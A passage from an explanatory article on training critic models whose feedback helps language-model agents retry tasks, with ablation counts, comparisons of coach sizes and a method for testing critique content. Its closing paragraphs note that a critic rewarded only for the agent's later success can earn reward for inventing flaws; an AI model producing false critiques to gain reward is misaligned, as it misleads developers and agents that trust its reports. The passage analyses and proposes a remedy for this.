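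max_φ U(φ, θ*(φ)), where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximises L(φ, θ)

Here U and L both stand for the chance that the agent's second answer is right. Because the critic and the agent have the same goal, this is equivalent to choosing both sets of weights together to maximise that chance. In practice, the method differs from ordinary joint training by an extra term in the critic's update. If G(θ) is the usual update, calculated from an agent with weights θ, the critic uses:

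(1 + λ)·G(θ) − λ·G(θ*)

The constant λ sets the strength of the extra term, and a recent checkpoint of the agent stands in for θ*.

Singh and colleagues tested the parts separately on 500 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. "Broken" answers were right before the feedback and wrong after it.

| Feedback | Agent | Fixed | Broken | Right in the end |
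|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | untrained | 61 | 13 | 177 |
| The same general message every time | trained | 89 | 52 | 198 |
| Trained critic | untrained | 80 | 36 | 190 |
| Trained critic, without the extra term | trained | 96 | 48 | 209 |
| Trained critic, full method | trained | 106 | 49 | 233 |

The general message was similar to "Please think carefully and generate a correct output" and contained no diagnosis. The agent trained with it still corrected more wrong answers than the untrained agent did with a trained critic. But it also changed more correct answers to wrong ones, so its net gain was 37 answers, compared with 44 for the untrained agent with the critic.

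The full method's 24-answer lead over the version without the extra term could be partly luck. The same untrained agent appears in two rows, and before any feedback it got 129 answers right in one and 146 in the other. The evidence for training both models is stronger, because the full method also beat the general message on two other benchmarks and with larger models.

### True advice and useful advice

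Singh and colleagues argue that correct feedback can be ineffective. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly. They measured whether answers improved and had a model rate how actionable the feedback was, but they didn't check whether the feedback was correct.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that weaker agents make worse use of advice. When they gave agents notes drawn from other mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate fell from 64.4% to 51.3% and Qwen3-4B's from 71.0% to 63.7%, while Qwen3-8B's rose slightly, from 77.2% to 78.4%. The smaller agents also had smaller coaches, so the notes they received may have been worse. But in another test, with Qwen3-4B as the agent and notes about the same problem, replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter coach with an 8-billion-parameter one made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent's ability to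 use notes is the main limit.

The evidence that false advice can help is more direct. The FrozenLake path is one example. In another, Fan and colleagues' agent wrongly divided by four, received a critique about a missing `print` statement, and got the right answer on its next attempt. The critique may have helped only by making the agent look again. Even accurate predictions of failure can do harm if they interrupt an agent at the wrong moment, so neither correctness nor usefulness guarantees the other.

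Developers can test whether a critique's content helps by comparing second attempts made after the real critique, after a plain request to try again, and after a critique written for a different run. If all three succeed equally often, the content doesn't help. If only the real critique raises the success rate, its content matters, but perhaps only because it gives the agent the answer. Testing the agent on a similar task without the critique would show whether that is the reason.

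How much it matters whether a critique is true depends on who uses it. If an agent reads it once and tries again, and the new attempt is reliably checked, a false critique that helps the agent succeed does little harm. A developer who reads the same critique may spend a day fixing the wrong part of the system. An agent that trains on it may apply a false lesson to other tasks, such as that the diagonals of all rectangles are diameters.

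For those uses, a developer could multiply V, the success of the second attempt, by R_meta, the second model's rating of whether the named flaws are real. A critique that invents flaws would then get no reward, even if the second attempt happened to succeed. A true critique that the agent can't use would also get no reward, so the developer should save such critiques for human readers before training makes the coach less likely to write them.
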